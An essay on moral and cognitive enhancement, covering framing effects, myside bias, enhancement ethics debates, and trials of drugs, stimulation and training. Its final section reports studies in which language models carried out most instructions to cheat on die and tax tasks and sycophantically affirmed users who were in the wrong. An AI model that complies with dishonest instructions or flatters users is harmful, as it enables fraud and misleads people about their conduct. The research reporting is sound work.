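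Wording alone can create disagreement. Given these percentages, two philosophers who read about deaths would make the same choice 67% of the time, and two who read about lives saved would do so 56% of the time. If each read a different version, they would agree only 40% of the time, less often than if they chose by tossing coins. An observer might attribute this disagreement to different values when the wording caused it. An observer could also make the reverse mistake, because commission members who all read the same briefing will agree more than their values warrant. Dube, for example, might vote one way after reading that the release has a nine-in-ten chance of harming nobody and another way after reading that it will kill 5 million people on average.

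David Mandel has argued for a more charitable explanation, that people might naturally read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, it makes sense to prefer the certain option in the first case and the gamble in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the same wording should then have the same effect each time, but its effect was weaker in the second scenario participants saw. Experts on such puzzles would also know that the numbers are meant to be exact, and they were no less susceptible to the wording.

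Tobia and colleagues argue that philosophers' intuitions are better evidence than ordinary people's only if they are both different and less open to irrelevant influences. They tested whether people judge an act differently when they imagine doing it themselves rather than someone else doing it. Philosophers were about as biased as other people, but in a different direction. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later studies have confirmed the findings about order. These failures don't seem to come from poor general reasoning, because in a study cited by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, philosophers did better than others on simple maths problems with tempting wrong answers.

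The trolley cases may make philosophers look less stable than they usually are. When Bourget and Chalmers checked their own survey, they also found a strong effect of order on the trolley problem. Among respondents who would not push the man, 67% of those who had already seen the footbridge case would divert the trolley, compared with 84% of those who had not. But when they checked every pair of questions in the survey, 9,900 comparisons in all, they found only one other effect that was about as clear. They would have expected one effect at that level of significance by chance.

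People's principles may also be more stable than their judgments about particular cases. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing one person as a means to saving others is worse than killing him as a side effect. In the earlier experiment, between 46% and 62% of philosophers endorsed it, depending on which case they saw first. In the later one, the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the order of cases may change what philosophers say about one of them without changing what they value. That would make the disagreement easier to resolve, because someone could show them both versions and ask which answer they stand by.

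### Intelligence and favouring one's own side

Human intelligence amplification would increase intelligence, which is different from philosophical training. Psychologists have studied whether intelligent people are less prone to *myside bias*, the tendency to judge evidence and arguments more favourably when they support what one already believes. Someone with less of it should be easier to persuade when wrong. Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013), in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, reviewed the research and concluded that the bias has very little to do with intelligence.

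One experiment measured how much more harshly people criticised a study when its results contradicted their opinions. People with greater verbal ability did this as much as anyone else. In another experiment, participants wrote arguments about controversial issues, such as whether people should be allowed to sell their organs, and showed a substantial bias towards their own side. The second task is closer to a dispute about values, because facts alone will not settle whether selling a kidney is wrong.

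Much of this research used university students, according to BPS's *What intelligence tests miss*. Students are mostly above average in intelligence, and a correlation is harder to detect in a group whose members are similar. So there may be a modest relationship across the whole population. But a planner would choose people who are already highly intelligent for enhancement, so students are a reasonable comparison.

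If intelligence leaves the bias unchanged, enhanced people could become more divided than everyone else, because they would get through more arguments. Suppose two people with opposite views each give full weight to arguments for their own side and half weight to the rest. If they read 10 equally strong arguments on each side, each counts 10 for their own view and 5 against it, a margin of 5. If they read 100 on each side, the margin grows to 50. Both become much more confident even though their bias hasn't changed.

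The result is different when one side has far more arguments. If 80 out of 100 arguments favour release, an opponent who gives the other side's arguments half weight counts 20 for her own side and 40 for the other, so she should change her mind. This happens whenever more than two-thirds of the arguments favour the other side. Greater intelligence would then tend to end disputes where the evidence is lopsided and harden those where it is balanced. Abbas's dispute about the risk could be the first kind. Dube and Eklund's is probably the second, since philosophers have produced plenty of respectable arguments on both sides. The model is crude because it treats every argument as new, whereas in practice later arguments for a view mostly repeat earlier ones.

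A stronger claim is that clever people are *more* biased, because they use their ability to defend their own side. The best-known evidence is the "motivated numeracy" experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues. They gave Americans a table of results from an invented study and asked what it showed. Comparing the raw counts gave the wrong answer, so people had to compare proportions. Suppose crime rose in 20 of 100 cities that banned carrying concealed handguns, and in 15 of 50 cities that did not. More cities with a ban saw a rise, but the proportion was lower (20% compared with 30%).

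For some participants the table was about a skin cream, and those who were good with numbers did better whatever their politics. For others it was about gun control, and numerate people did better mainly when the right answer suited their politics. As a result, liberals and conservatives were furthest apart among the most numerate. Kahan and colleagues suggested that people accept a convenient first impression, and that only numerate people can find the flaw in an inconvenient one.

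Later preregistered replications, in which researchers commit to their analysis before they see the data, did not reliably reproduce the finding that the bias grows with numerical ability. Together with the research on myside bias, this makes it more likely that ability has little effect in either direction. We can't assume that enhanced people would be fair-minded, but the claim that cleverness itself polarises people is also weak. Moreover, the experiment was about a factual question, whether a ban reduces crime. People who agreed about the numbers could still disagree about how to weigh safety against the freedom to carry a gun.

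### Trends in national values

The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about religion, family, authority and tolerance since 1981. Its best-known finding is that as countries become richer and more secure, their people tend to move towards secular values and self-expression, which includes tolerance of different ways of living. This looks like the trend that Huemer and others cite as evidence of moral progress. But Jackson and Medvedev analysed four decades of the survey's data in *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024) and found that countries' values had moved further apart overall. The gap had grown most on tolerance and self-expression, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world.

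Both findings can be true, because countries can move in the same direction at different speeds. If acceptance of divorce rises from 40% to 80% in one country and from 20% to 35% in another, both have become more tolerant, but the gap between them has grown from 20 points to 45.

Whether such a gap will last depends on where opinion in the slower country is heading. Suppose opinion in both countries follows the same S-shaped path, changing slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, but one country is 20 years behind.

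| Year | Acceptance in the first country | Acceptance in the second country | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 2% | 10 points |
| 30 | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| 60 | 98% | 88% | 10 points |

A researcher who compared only the first 30 years would correctly report a large divergence between two countries that will end up almost in agreement. The data for those years would be the same if the second country then stayed at 27%. Jackson and Medvedev also found that neighbouring countries had become more alike, which fits lasting disagreement better because it suggests that regions may be settling on different values. But neighbours also tend to develop at similar times, so the finding doesn't rule out eventual agreement.

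National trends are weaker evidence about reasoning than either the surveys of philosophers or the experiments. Countries that became better educated usually also became richer, safer and more exposed to foreign media, and any of these could have changed people's values. The survey's questions also mix policies with deeper values. A person may come to accept divorce because she now values freedom more than tradition, or because she has learned that children can do well after their parents separate. Her survey answer would be the same in both cases, even though her values didn't change in the second.

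## Choosing what to enhance: reasoning, self-control or moral motivation

A planner who could afford only one treatment for the five commissioners would have to choose what to improve. In *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced*, Persson and Savulescu (2017) want people to care more about doing right, a position they have defended since 2008. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) rejects treatments aimed at specifically moral traits and relies on upbringing, education and general cognitive enhancement. In *Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement*, Schaefer (2015) favours better reasoning and more self-control, so that people work out for themselves what is right and then do it.

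### Why greater intelligence might be dangerous

Most people with a car could kill several people today by driving into a crowd, but very few will ever have the chance to save as many. Persson and Savulescu think it is generally easier to harm people than to help them. A rescuer has to find lives under a threat that she can avert, whereas an attacker can strike almost anywhere. There are also far more ways to damage a living body than to improve it. Technology increases our power to do both, but they argue that the power to harm remains greater, and that nuclear weapons have made it possible to cause "ultimate harm", meaning the end of worthwhile life on Earth forever. They also describe how Australian scientists accidentally produced a strain of mousepox that killed almost every infected mouse, and published the work online. Terrorists might modify smallpox in a similar way.

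Harris cites the eradication of smallpox as a benefit on the same scale as great harms. His example does not refute the argument, because no number of lives saved can make up for a disaster that kills everyone.

If cognitive enhancement speeds up science, more people will be able to build such weapons. Suppose each person with this ability has a one-in-100,000 chance of using it in a given year. With 1,000 such people, the annual risk of an attack is about 1%, and with a million, an attack in any given year is almost certain.

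The same arithmetic limits what moral enhancement could achieve. A treatment that cut everyone's chance of misuse by 90% would still leave about a 63% chance each year of at least one misuse among the million people. The risk would be the same if the treatment worked perfectly on nine people in ten but missed the tenth, and the people it missed would probably include the most dangerous. Treating a whole population is therefore a poor defence against rare murderers. The case for moral enhancement is better when a few people hold unusual power and a planner can treat all of them, as with the commission.

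### Strengthening altruism and the sense of justice

Persson and Savulescu count an intervention as moral enhancement only if it makes a person more disposed to try to do what she thinks she ought to do, for its own sake. Swimming lessons don't qualify, even though they enable her to rescue more people, and neither does the threat of prison, even though it may improve her conduct. They believe this disposition has two main parts, altruism and a sense of justice, and that both have a biological basis that drugs, brain treatments or genetic changes could modify.

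Persson and Savulescu attribute the weakness of these motives to evolution. Human beings lived for most of their history in small groups with simple tools, so they feel most for relatives, friends and people they can see. Their sympathy also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of people who need help. Someone may feel about as sorry for 100 victims as for one, although helping 100 may require 100 times the sacrifice. Persson and Savulescu attribute the stronger attraction of nearer rewards to the same history, and think it often explains weakness of will.

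Better moral reasoning could make such motives even less adequate. It might convince someone that failing to help is almost as bad as doing harm, or that future people and animals matter much more than she had thought. Suppose she used to give 2% of her income and thought she should give 3%. She now thinks she should give 20% but gives only 4%. She gives twice as much as before, but the gap between her judgement and her conduct has grown from 1 percentage point to 16, so by that measure better reasoning has made her more akratic.

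Stronger moral motives might also move Brandt, who knows the facts but does not care. Persson and Savulescu observe that neither therapy nor reasoning has made psychopaths more concerned about others, but they hope that biomedical treatment could. Stronger concern for future people could also help Costa act on her better judgement despite the lure of the money.

Greater concern for others can be misdirected. A drug that doubled all of Costa's sympathies might make her feel more for the patients she meets, and vote for their release with a clearer conscience. *Moral Neuroenhancement* (2017) cites the economist Thomas Schelling's example that many people would send small donations for a six-year-old girl who needs an operation, but few would pay a tax to prevent a slight rise in hospital deaths. More empathy would not correct this. *Moral Neuroenhancement* therefore recommends strengthening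 a person's ability to recognise when empathy should guide her, and to feel or suppress it accordingly. This ability depends partly on reasoning and partly on self-control.

Treating weak motivation as a deficiency that a drug could correct also ignores the thinking involved in motivation. Pity alone may lead someone to give away money that her children need. On Aristotle's view, a good person has learned to feel pity towards the right people and to the right degree, which a drug doesn't teach. Persson and Savulescu accept much of this. They say that people must use moral reasoning to decide how far altruism should extend and what justice requires, and that biomedical treatment should supplement moral education.

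*Moral Neuroenhancement* describes Nicholas Agar's view that treatment may succeed in bringing a person up to normal moral functioning, because the problem is often a single identifiable defect, such as a psychopath's lack of empathy. On his view, raising someone above the normal range would require several dispositions to change together and stay in balance, and a mistake could leave the person worse than before. Plans that begin by selecting unusually kind people would therefore enhance the people for whom Agar thinks moral enhancement is most likely to go wrong.

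### Whether people need the freedom to do wrong

Harris objects that moral enhancement threatens the freedom to do wrong, which he thinks virtue requires. *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (Persson and Savulescu, 2013) quotes him calling the space between knowing the good and doing it "a region entirely inhabited by freedom". Akrasia occurs in that space, so on this view a complete cure would take away that freedom. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* also quotes him opposing measures that make immoral acts impossible rather than giving people reasons not to commit them.

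Persson and Savulescu reply with a dilemma. If people can be free even when earlier causes determine everything they do, a treatment that causes Costa to act on her moral reasons would leave her as free as a morally perfect person who never needed it. If freedom instead requires choices that causes do not fully determine, no treatment could fully determine her vote, so her freedom would survive, though the treatment would sometimes fail.

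The second half of this reply needs more argument. A treatment could lower the chance that Costa votes for the money from 50% to 1% without determining anything, and someone who values open choices might think she had lost something. But a good upbringing, which Harris recommends, can have the same effect. He therefore can't object merely to people becoming reliably good, so his objection has to concern *how* a treatment changes behaviour.

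The imaginary God Machine shows why the method matters. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, describe it as a computer that predicts people's decisions and prevents them from deciding to commit atrocities. In *Enharrisment*, their later reply to Harris, they accept that such a machine would undermine freedom and would not count as moral enhancement, but they think it might still be justified. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* similarly notes that interventions that restrict only what people can do may leave their motives as bad as before. A machine that blocked Brandt's vote would protect the people his vote endangers without improving Brandt himself. A planner has to decide whether the aim is to improve the commissioners or their decisions.

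Vojin Rakić raised a different objection in 2014. He argued that Harris relies so heavily on cognitive enhancement that he gives too little attention to the gap between what people believe is right and what they do. This seems correct. Even if freedom makes the gap valuable, that is no reason to expect better reasoning to close it. Harris himself says that people are lamentably bad at doing what they know they should. Rakić rejects compulsory moral enhancement, however, and recommends that people choose it for themselves.

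Voluntary treatment largely avoids the worry about freedom, at least for weak-willed people. Douglas (2013), in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, points out that temptation often prevents people from using a capacity for moral conduct they already have. *Moral Neuroenhancement* gives the example of a would-be murderer who has a friend lock him in his room on days when he expects to be tempted. Costa could likewise ask for treatment before the vote, and it would be odd to call her less free for getting what she wanted. But Brandt would not ask, so making treatment voluntary protects freedom but misses the people who care least.

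### Whether cognitive enhancement has to come first

Safe and effective moral enhancement does not exist yet. Harris argues that if cognitive enhancement has to wait for it, people will keep dying from diseases that enhanced scientists might have cured. Fenton, in *The Perils of Failing to Enhance*, adds that moral enhancement depends on scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement could accelerate. Stopping that progress to keep new weapons from dangerous people may therefore also prevent the moral enhancement that was meant to reduce the danger.

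Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, propose a two-stage solution. At first, only researchers developing moral enhancement would receive new cognitive enhancements, under regulation. Once they had produced a safe and effective moral treatment, anyone else who wanted cognitive enhancement would have to accept the moral treatment first.

Under the entry requirement, Brandt might accept moral treatment in order to become cleverer. If the treatment worked, his selfish reason for taking it would no longer matter much. The first stage is riskier, because a drug that improves a researcher's memory and concentration will improve them for every purpose, including designing a weapon or making money. Until the moral treatment exists, the plan relies on choosing trustworthy researchers and supervising them. If the researchers disagree about what makes a person morally better, they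 will also disagree about whether they have succeeded.

In *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Carter and Gordon question whether anyone can pursue cognitive and moral enhancement separately. They argue that cognitive enhancement aims at cognitive flourishing, which includes wisdom as well as knowledge. One of their examples is Derek, who memorises so many sports statistics that his relationships suffer and he can't make ordinary decisions. His mind is not flourishing, even though he knows more facts than most people. Another is Matilda, who accepts a columnist's good advice about how to live without understanding any of it. Carter and Gordon think wisdom is a moral good as well as a cognitive one, partly because most theories of wisdom hold that a wise person can't be wicked.

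They also argue in the other direction. Moral flourishing requires emotions such as gratitude and compassion, and many philosophers think emotions are judgements or at least include them. On this view, feeling grateful involves judging that someone has done you a favour, so a treatment that makes someone's gratitude more appropriate must also improve her judgement.

This is a good argument about what an ideal enhancement would aim at, but a drug that improves recall does not necessarily make someone wiser. If wisdom excludes wickedness by definition, a planner must check that Brandt is no longer wicked before calling him wise, and higher test scores won't show that. Carter and Gordon also reject Plato's view that people always do what they know to be right, so even the knowledge that comes with wisdom may not cure Costa. Their practical advice is more useful than the argument. They suggest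 putting aside the labels "cognitive" and "moral" and asking which trait a treatment improves, how well it works, what else it changes, and whether people will treat each other better as a result.

### Improving people without choosing their values

Schaefer distinguishes direct from indirect moral enhancement. If an enhancer believes that future lives count fully and treats Dube until Dube agrees, the enhancement is direct. An indirect enhancer improves how Dube forms and acts on moral views, without deciding in advance what those views should be.

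Schaefer's main objection to large-scale direct enhancement comes from John Stuart Mill's defence of free speech. The people who run such a programme may be wrong, and a successful programme would leave few people who could tell them so. If officials in 1800 had had an effective moral drug, they might have used it to make people more obedient and more respectful of slave owners' property rights. Schaefer also thinks it is valuable for people to reach moral views through their own reasoning and for those views to be their own, and direct enhancement threatens both.

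Schaefer argues that this objection applies even to altruism and justice, which almost everyone approves of, because an enhancer would have to decide what justice is and how much altruism morality demands. Persson and Savulescu themselves describe the content of justice as one of the most controversial issues in moral philosophy. Some people think justice means getting what one deserves, while others think it means having what one has a right to, or equality. A treatment based on one of these views would impose it on people who disagree. A treatment could instead strengthen each person's desire to do whatever she already considers just, but that would make Dube and Eklund more determined to oppose each other.

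A defender might answer that a society without moral progress is better than no society at all. Schaefer replies with Mill's example of the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, who persecuted Christians because he thought his society's survival required unity. Unlike other mistakes, suppressing dissent also removes the means of discovering mistakes, so the next catastrophe may come from an error that only a dissenter would have noticed. This is a strong reason for caution, but Schaefer allows that the need to save humanity might outweigh it.

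*Moral Neuroenhancement* doubts that direct enhancement is worse than some ordinary moral education, since parents teach children to be kind long before they can explain why. One difference is that millions of families teach different values, which preserves dissent in a way that a single national programme would not. Even treating only five commissioners is closer to a national programme than it seems, because those five might settle the matter for everyone.

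Schaefer recommends improving reasoning through better logic, clearer concepts and less bias, including less sensitivity to the wording of a question. These are sensible targets, but neither graduate training in philosophy nor instructions to reflect did much to reduce such effects in the experiments described earlier. Schaefer suggests addressing weakness of will by helping people strengthen their wills generally, or by letting them weaken particular desires they wish they did not have. For example, a miser who wants to be generous could take a drug against greed, provided nobody pressured him to.

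Indirect enhancement is hard to evaluate. Enhancers can't judge it by whether people reach the right moral conclusions, because that would make their own opinions the standard again. Schaefer would check the processes instead. A researcher could record whether people contradict themselves less, or keep more of the promises they made to themselves. Costa would pass such a test if she voted as she had said she should, but a fanatic who acted consistently on his convictions would pass it too.

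### What drugs, brain stimulation and training have achieved

The trials so far have tested modest treatments, mostly for short periods. Researchers often report effect sizes in standard deviations, and an effect of 0.2 would move an average person to about the 58th percentile.

In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled trials that gave healthy adults a single dose of a stimulant. Methylphenidate improved performance on cognitive tests by 0.21 standard deviations overall, with larger effects on recall (0.43), sustained attention (0.42) and inhibitory control (0.27). Modafinil, which doctors prescribe for excessive sleepiness, improved performance by 0.12, and dextroamphetamine had no clear effect. If an effect of 0.21 carried over to intelligence tests, it would be worth about 3 IQ points, while the smaller gain that advocates of intelligence amplification imagine is about 30.

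Remembering more words from a list is also very different from judging a dangerous technology. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 healthy people difficult puzzles that involved packing the most valuable set of items into a limited space. On stimulants, people worked longer and tried more moves, but they chose their moves less well. Those who did better than average on a placebo tended to fall below average on methylphenidate. The study was small, but it suggests that stimulants could help least with the highly able people a planner would choose.

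Michel Maréchal and colleagues (2017) tested honesty by asking people to roll a die in private and report the results, some of which earned them money. Nobody could catch an individual lying, but the researchers could estimate the amount of cheating from how much more often people reported winning rolls than chance would predict. Passing a weak electric current through the scalp over the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region towards the front of the brain, reduced cheating by more than half.

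About 8% of participants cheated at every opportunity, and stimulation did not reduce their number. It seems to have helped people who felt torn between honesty and money, as Costa does, but not people like Brandt. It had no effect on choices about risk or delayed rewards, so it did not work by making people more patient. It also did not reduce cheating when the money went to somebody else, so it might not help a commissioner who bent the rules for a cause she believed in.

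The experiment measured small lies told during stimulation and did not test whether people would resist a large sum of money months later. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* concludes from the wider evidence that stimulation is unlikely to improve morality universally and will more probably change some moral decisions but not others.

Oxytocin, a hormone that people can take as a nasal spray, once looked like the most promising moral drug. In a 2005 experiment, Michael Kosfeld and colleagues found that investors who had taken it entrusted about 17% more money to strangers. But in 2020 Carolyn Declerck and colleagues published a replication with 677 participants, using an analysis registered in advance, and found no overall effect on trust. A Belgian laboratory also found no reliable effect when it combined its published and unpublished oxytocin studies.

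Even if oxytocin does work, it may make people favour their own group. Persson and Savulescu describe experiments in which people who had taken it were more willing to sacrifice someone of another race to save several others than to sacrifice someone of their own race. They call this frustrating, since they want to extend sympathy to strangers. The finding about trust has held up poorly, so this one needs careful replication too. But it shows why we should ask whom any drug that increases sympathy makes people sympathise with, and whether that includes people not yet born, who belong to nobody's familiar group.

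Self-control training programmes typically ask people to practise small acts of restraint, such as using their non-dominant hand for everyday tasks, for a few weeks in the hope of improving their self-control generally. Malte Friese and colleagues (2017) pooled 33 studies and found an average improvement of 0.30 standard deviations. After correcting for the likelihood that successful studies are published more easily, they estimated an improvement of between 0.13 and 0.24. Eleanor Miles and colleagues (2016) gave 174 people a six-week programme and found no improvement.

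If the true effect of training is 0.2 standard deviations, about 42% of trained people would still have less self-control than the average untrained person. A planner would get a bigger improvement by selecting the more self-controlled half of the candidates without training anyone, because that half averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean.

**Drugs that reduce appetite.** Some medicines for diabetes and obesity may also reduce the desire for alcohol. Christian Hendershot and colleagues (2025) gave 48 adults with alcohol use disorder either low doses of one such drug, semaglutide, or a placebo for nine weeks. When the researchers later offered them alcohol in a laboratory, those on semaglutide drank less, a medium to large effect. In daily life they reported less craving and fewer drinks per drinking day, but they did not drink on significantly fewer days. In an earlier 26-week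 trial of a related drug, exenatide, with 127 patients, Mette Klausen and colleagues (2022) found no overall reduction in heavy drinking, though patients with obesity seemed to benefit.

These drugs reduce temptation without strengthening the will. If Sam no longer wanted another glass of wine, he could go to bed without a struggle. But the trials don't measure akrasia. The people in the semaglutide trial were not seeking treatment for their drinking, so many may not have been drinking against their own judgement. It is also hard to see what drug would help Costa in the same way. A drug that removed her wish to be rich might also remove ambitions she values, whereas selling her shares would remove only the temptation.

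None of these treatments would turn a weak-willed person into a reliable one. Their effects on cognition or self-control in general are small, and the larger effects are limited to specific behaviours, namely cheating less for one's own benefit or drinking less in one sitting. Nobody has shown that any of these treatments makes people act more often on their considered moral judgement about something important.

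### Strong will behind a mistaken judgement

Even a treatment that worked could do harm, because self-control also helps people carry out bad decisions. Huckleberry Finn, for example, would have handed over Jim if his resolve had been stronger.

Schaefer replies that Huck is memorable because his case is so unusual, and that people more often fail to give as much or be as honest as they think they should. In the earlier thesis, Schaefer argues more generally that a judgement about what is best all things considered is usually a better guide than a contrary inclination, though it can still be wrong. In making the judgement, people can decide how much the inclination should count, whereas the inclination does not reflect their other reasons.

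This is plausible on average, but not all lapses are random. Huck lapses because he is fond of Jim, and his fondness responds to something his principles leave out. If people lapse more often when they have judged wrongly, their lapses correct some of their errors.

Take a choice between two options, one right and one wrong. A person judges correctly with probability *r*. She lapses with probability *a* when her judgement is right and *b* when it is wrong. Removing all her lapses improves her conduct only if

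*r* × *a* > (1 − *r*) × *b*

The left side is the chance that weakness of will stops someone from acting on a right decision, and the right side is the chance that it stops them from acting on a wrong one.

| Judges correctly | Lapses when right | Lapses when wrong | Acts rightly now | Acts rightly without lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 20% | 68% | 80% |
| 80% | 20% | 60% | 76% | 80% |
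| 70% | 20% | 60% | 74% | 70% |

In the last row, a person whose judgement is right most of the time behaves worse after the cure. The calculation also treats all errors as equally serious. If acting on a wrong decision is much worse than failing to act on a right one, curing akrasia could do harm even in the first row.

Strengthening self-control also removes another safeguard, the chance that a member of a group will lose her nerve and block a bad decision. Five commissioners might all wrongly believe that they ought to approve a disastrous release, under rules that require them to be unanimous. If each independently has a 10% chance of losing her nerve, there is a 41% chance that at least one will refuse. A treatment that cut each commissioner's chance to 1% would reduce the chance of a refusal to 5%. Tests of how reliably the commissioners kept their resolutions would not reveal this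 loss.

Much also depends on whether a person's considered judgement is about what is moral or what is best overall. Schaefer counts it as an improvement when people act on what they judge best overall, even if they don't give morality the final say. He thinks this is safe because few people regard morality as completely irrelevant. But Brandt may be one of those few, and power may attract others like him. More self-control would help him wait, keep his story straight and pass up small bribes that might expose him.

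These dangers are a reason to test people's judgement before strengthening their resolve. A planner could ask Costa to defend her view to opponents and offer her the treatment only if she still held it afterwards. That would give little protection against an error her opponents shared, so she should also be able to stop the treatment if she changed her mind.

The table shows how enhancing each of the three targets would affect the failings that a planner might hope to reduce. The entries describe treatments that work as intended, but no existing treatment does so reliably.

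| Failing | Better reasoning | Stronger self-control | Stronger moral motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Reduces it where good evidence exists | Leaves it alone, and makes people act on their mistakes more reliably | Leaves it alone, and may add zeal to a mistake |
| Indifference | Leaves it alone, and makes selfish people more capable | Leaves it alone, and makes selfish plans more reliable | Could reduce it, though indifferent people may refuse treatment |
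| Akrasia | Removes lapses that come from a mistaken judgement, but may reveal duties that are harder to fulfil | Reduces it | Reduces it if concern grows for the right people, and worsens it if a rival sympathy grows faster |
| Self-deception | Could reduce it or supply better excuses | May reduce the need for excuses, but does not correct a false belief | May weaken the selfish motive, or supply a noble-sounding excuse |
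| Value divergence | Ends disputes that rest on factual or logical errors and leaves the rest | Leaves it alone, and makes each side pursue its values more steadily | Makes each side more determined, unless the treatment imposes one side's values |

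## Judging AI assistance as a form of enhancement

People who ask a chatbot for advice are already adding a machine's reasoning to their own, without a drug or a brain implant. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly half of American adults under 30 have sought relationship advice from AI. Researchers have run large experiments on how AI systems affect lying, apologising, giving to charity and political disagreement. These experiments usually compared one way of using AI with another, so the results depend heavily on what the system was set up to do.

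### Advisers that apply the user's own values

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, propose software that would tell people what to do according to their own moral standards. They begin with three human failings: people miss relevant information, make judgements that conflict with their own principles, and can fail to act on their judgements through weakness of will. In their simplest example, someone wants to recycle a cup but doesn't know what it is made of or where a bin's waste goes.

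The user of an artificial moral adviser would enter her values, or answer questions about cases so that the software could work out her rules. The software would then gather the facts and rank her options by how well they fit those rules. Like Firth's ideal observer, it would be consistent and have no stake in the outcome. But its advice would be conditional on her own principles.

Such an adviser could correct Abbas's estimate of the risk. It would help much less with weakness of will, because someone who learns which bin to use still has to walk to it. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that the adviser could also use stories or other cues to encourage sympathy, but most of their proposal concerns information. Costa's adviser would tell her that, by her own standards, she should vote no, which she already knows.

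The adviser would also leave Dube and Eklund's disagreement in place. Each person's copy would use the weight that person gives to future lives, so the two copies would correctly recommend different votes. Giubilini and Savulescu imagine separate Catholic and utilitarian versions, but they expect users to revise their principles when the advice is hard to accept. A utilitarian who learns that she should give away half her income might decide to give a third, or might give up utilitarianism. Philosophers call the result of such mutual adjustment between principles and judgements *reflective equilibrium*, but two users could reach it by adjusting in opposite directions.

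A panel of moral experts would add filters to keep bad people from using the adviser for bad ends, for example by blocking advice to kill or steal. Such basic filters would not stop Brandt, because voting for a risky medical technology involves neither killing nor stealing. Stricter filters would require the experts to agree on contested questions such as eating meat, on which philosophers are almost evenly split.

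Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) object in *Artificial Moral Advisors* that there is no universal consensus on which values to build into the software, that principles conflict, and that every principle has exceptions. Someone who enters "tell the truth" and "protect my friends" has not told the software what to advise when a violent man asks where her friend is hiding. Liu and colleagues add, as a separate problem, that even a perfectly configured adviser might not make people act more morally, and that if it did, they might not have become better people.

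In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) argue that people who merely obey an adviser have not improved. They distinguish *deference* from *inspiration*. Sonja defers to Rahij if she believes it is raining because he says so, but he inspires her if he points at the window and she sees the rain for herself. A person who defers to moral advice may act well, but her motives stay the same, and she will return to her old conduct if she loses the adviser. She may also lose moral skill from lack of practice, as people who always follow a GPS get worse at finding their way. Landes and colleagues therefore favour the Socratic assistant proposed by Lara and Deckers, which questions users instead of telling them what to do.

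A Socratic assistant might ask Costa how she would vote if her shares were worthless. That would make it harder for her to deceive herself about her reasons, but it might not change her vote. Ethics professors have asked themselves searching questions for years, yet they behave much like other professors. Landes and colleagues support their view with arguments about knowledge and understanding rather than experiments, and *Limitations of Computational Morality* notes that empirical studies of moral advisers' influence are still scarce.

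### Delegation and dishonesty

We have better evidence about what people do when they give a machine a task. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) showed people ten die rolls and paid them one cent for every point they reported, so reporting only sixes earned the most. Some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves, and the rest used one of three ways to instruct a simple program to report for them.

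| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | About 95% |
| By writing a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the program | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the results for those who did were very similar. Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the moral discomfort of seeing oneself as dishonest. A person who writes "if the roll is one, report six" has to spell out the lie, but she can avoid this by turning a dial towards profit and leaving the program to generate the false report.

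The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect. The dial had seven settings and the researchers counted only one as honest, so people who set it at random would have seemed honest about 14% of the time. But the drop in honesty is not just a product of this classification, because the main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the size of the reported rolls instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

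A participant who reports a false six while thinking it wrong shows weakness of will. One who sets the dial to profit can tell herself that she only chose a goal, which is closer to self-deception. Costa might be unable to write a speech in favour of release herself, but find it easy to ask an AI system for "the position that best balances the commission's aims and mine". If she never noticed a conflict, more self-control would not help her.

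In the next experiment, participants gave instructions in ordinary language instead of using a dial. About a quarter of the 390 participants asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as among those who wrote explicit rules. They did not ask for significantly more cheating from machines than from human agents, though in a similar experiment on tax evasion they asked machines for slightly more. The agents differed more in how they responded. Across the two tasks, people carried out only about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though they lost money by refusing. Four language models carried out about 60% of these instructions in the tax task and about 95% in the die task.

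A human assistant's reluctance can therefore protect a weak-willed person, and she loses that protection if she replaces the assistant with an obedient program. Köbis and colleagues tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. In the die task, three of the four models still cheated most of the time after a general reminder about fairness and integrity. Forbidding the particular lie at the end of the user's request worked best, but a planner would then have to foresee how each user might misuse her assistant.

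Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this effect in a game where a group risks losing its money unless its members contribute enough to a common fund. Timing might partly explain why delegation improves behavior in some cases and worsens it in others. Someone who programs an agent before a game starts chooses before she faces temptation, and people with present bias plan better than they act. If so, delegation would help Costa most if she gave precise instructions months before the vote, and least if she gave vague ones on the day.

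### Flattery and the belief that one is right

A person who asks for advice about a quarrel usually tells only her own side. Cheng and colleagues tested whether AI models make up for this or simply agree, a tendency called *sycophancy*. Across 11 leading models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases when tested on 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

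In one experiment, 800 people each talked to an AI model about a real conflict from their own lives. One version of the model took the participant's side and the other did not. After eight rounds, people who had used the flattering version were 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. In two further experiments with imagined conflicts, flattering replies reduced willingness to repair by 28% and 21%. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received flattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

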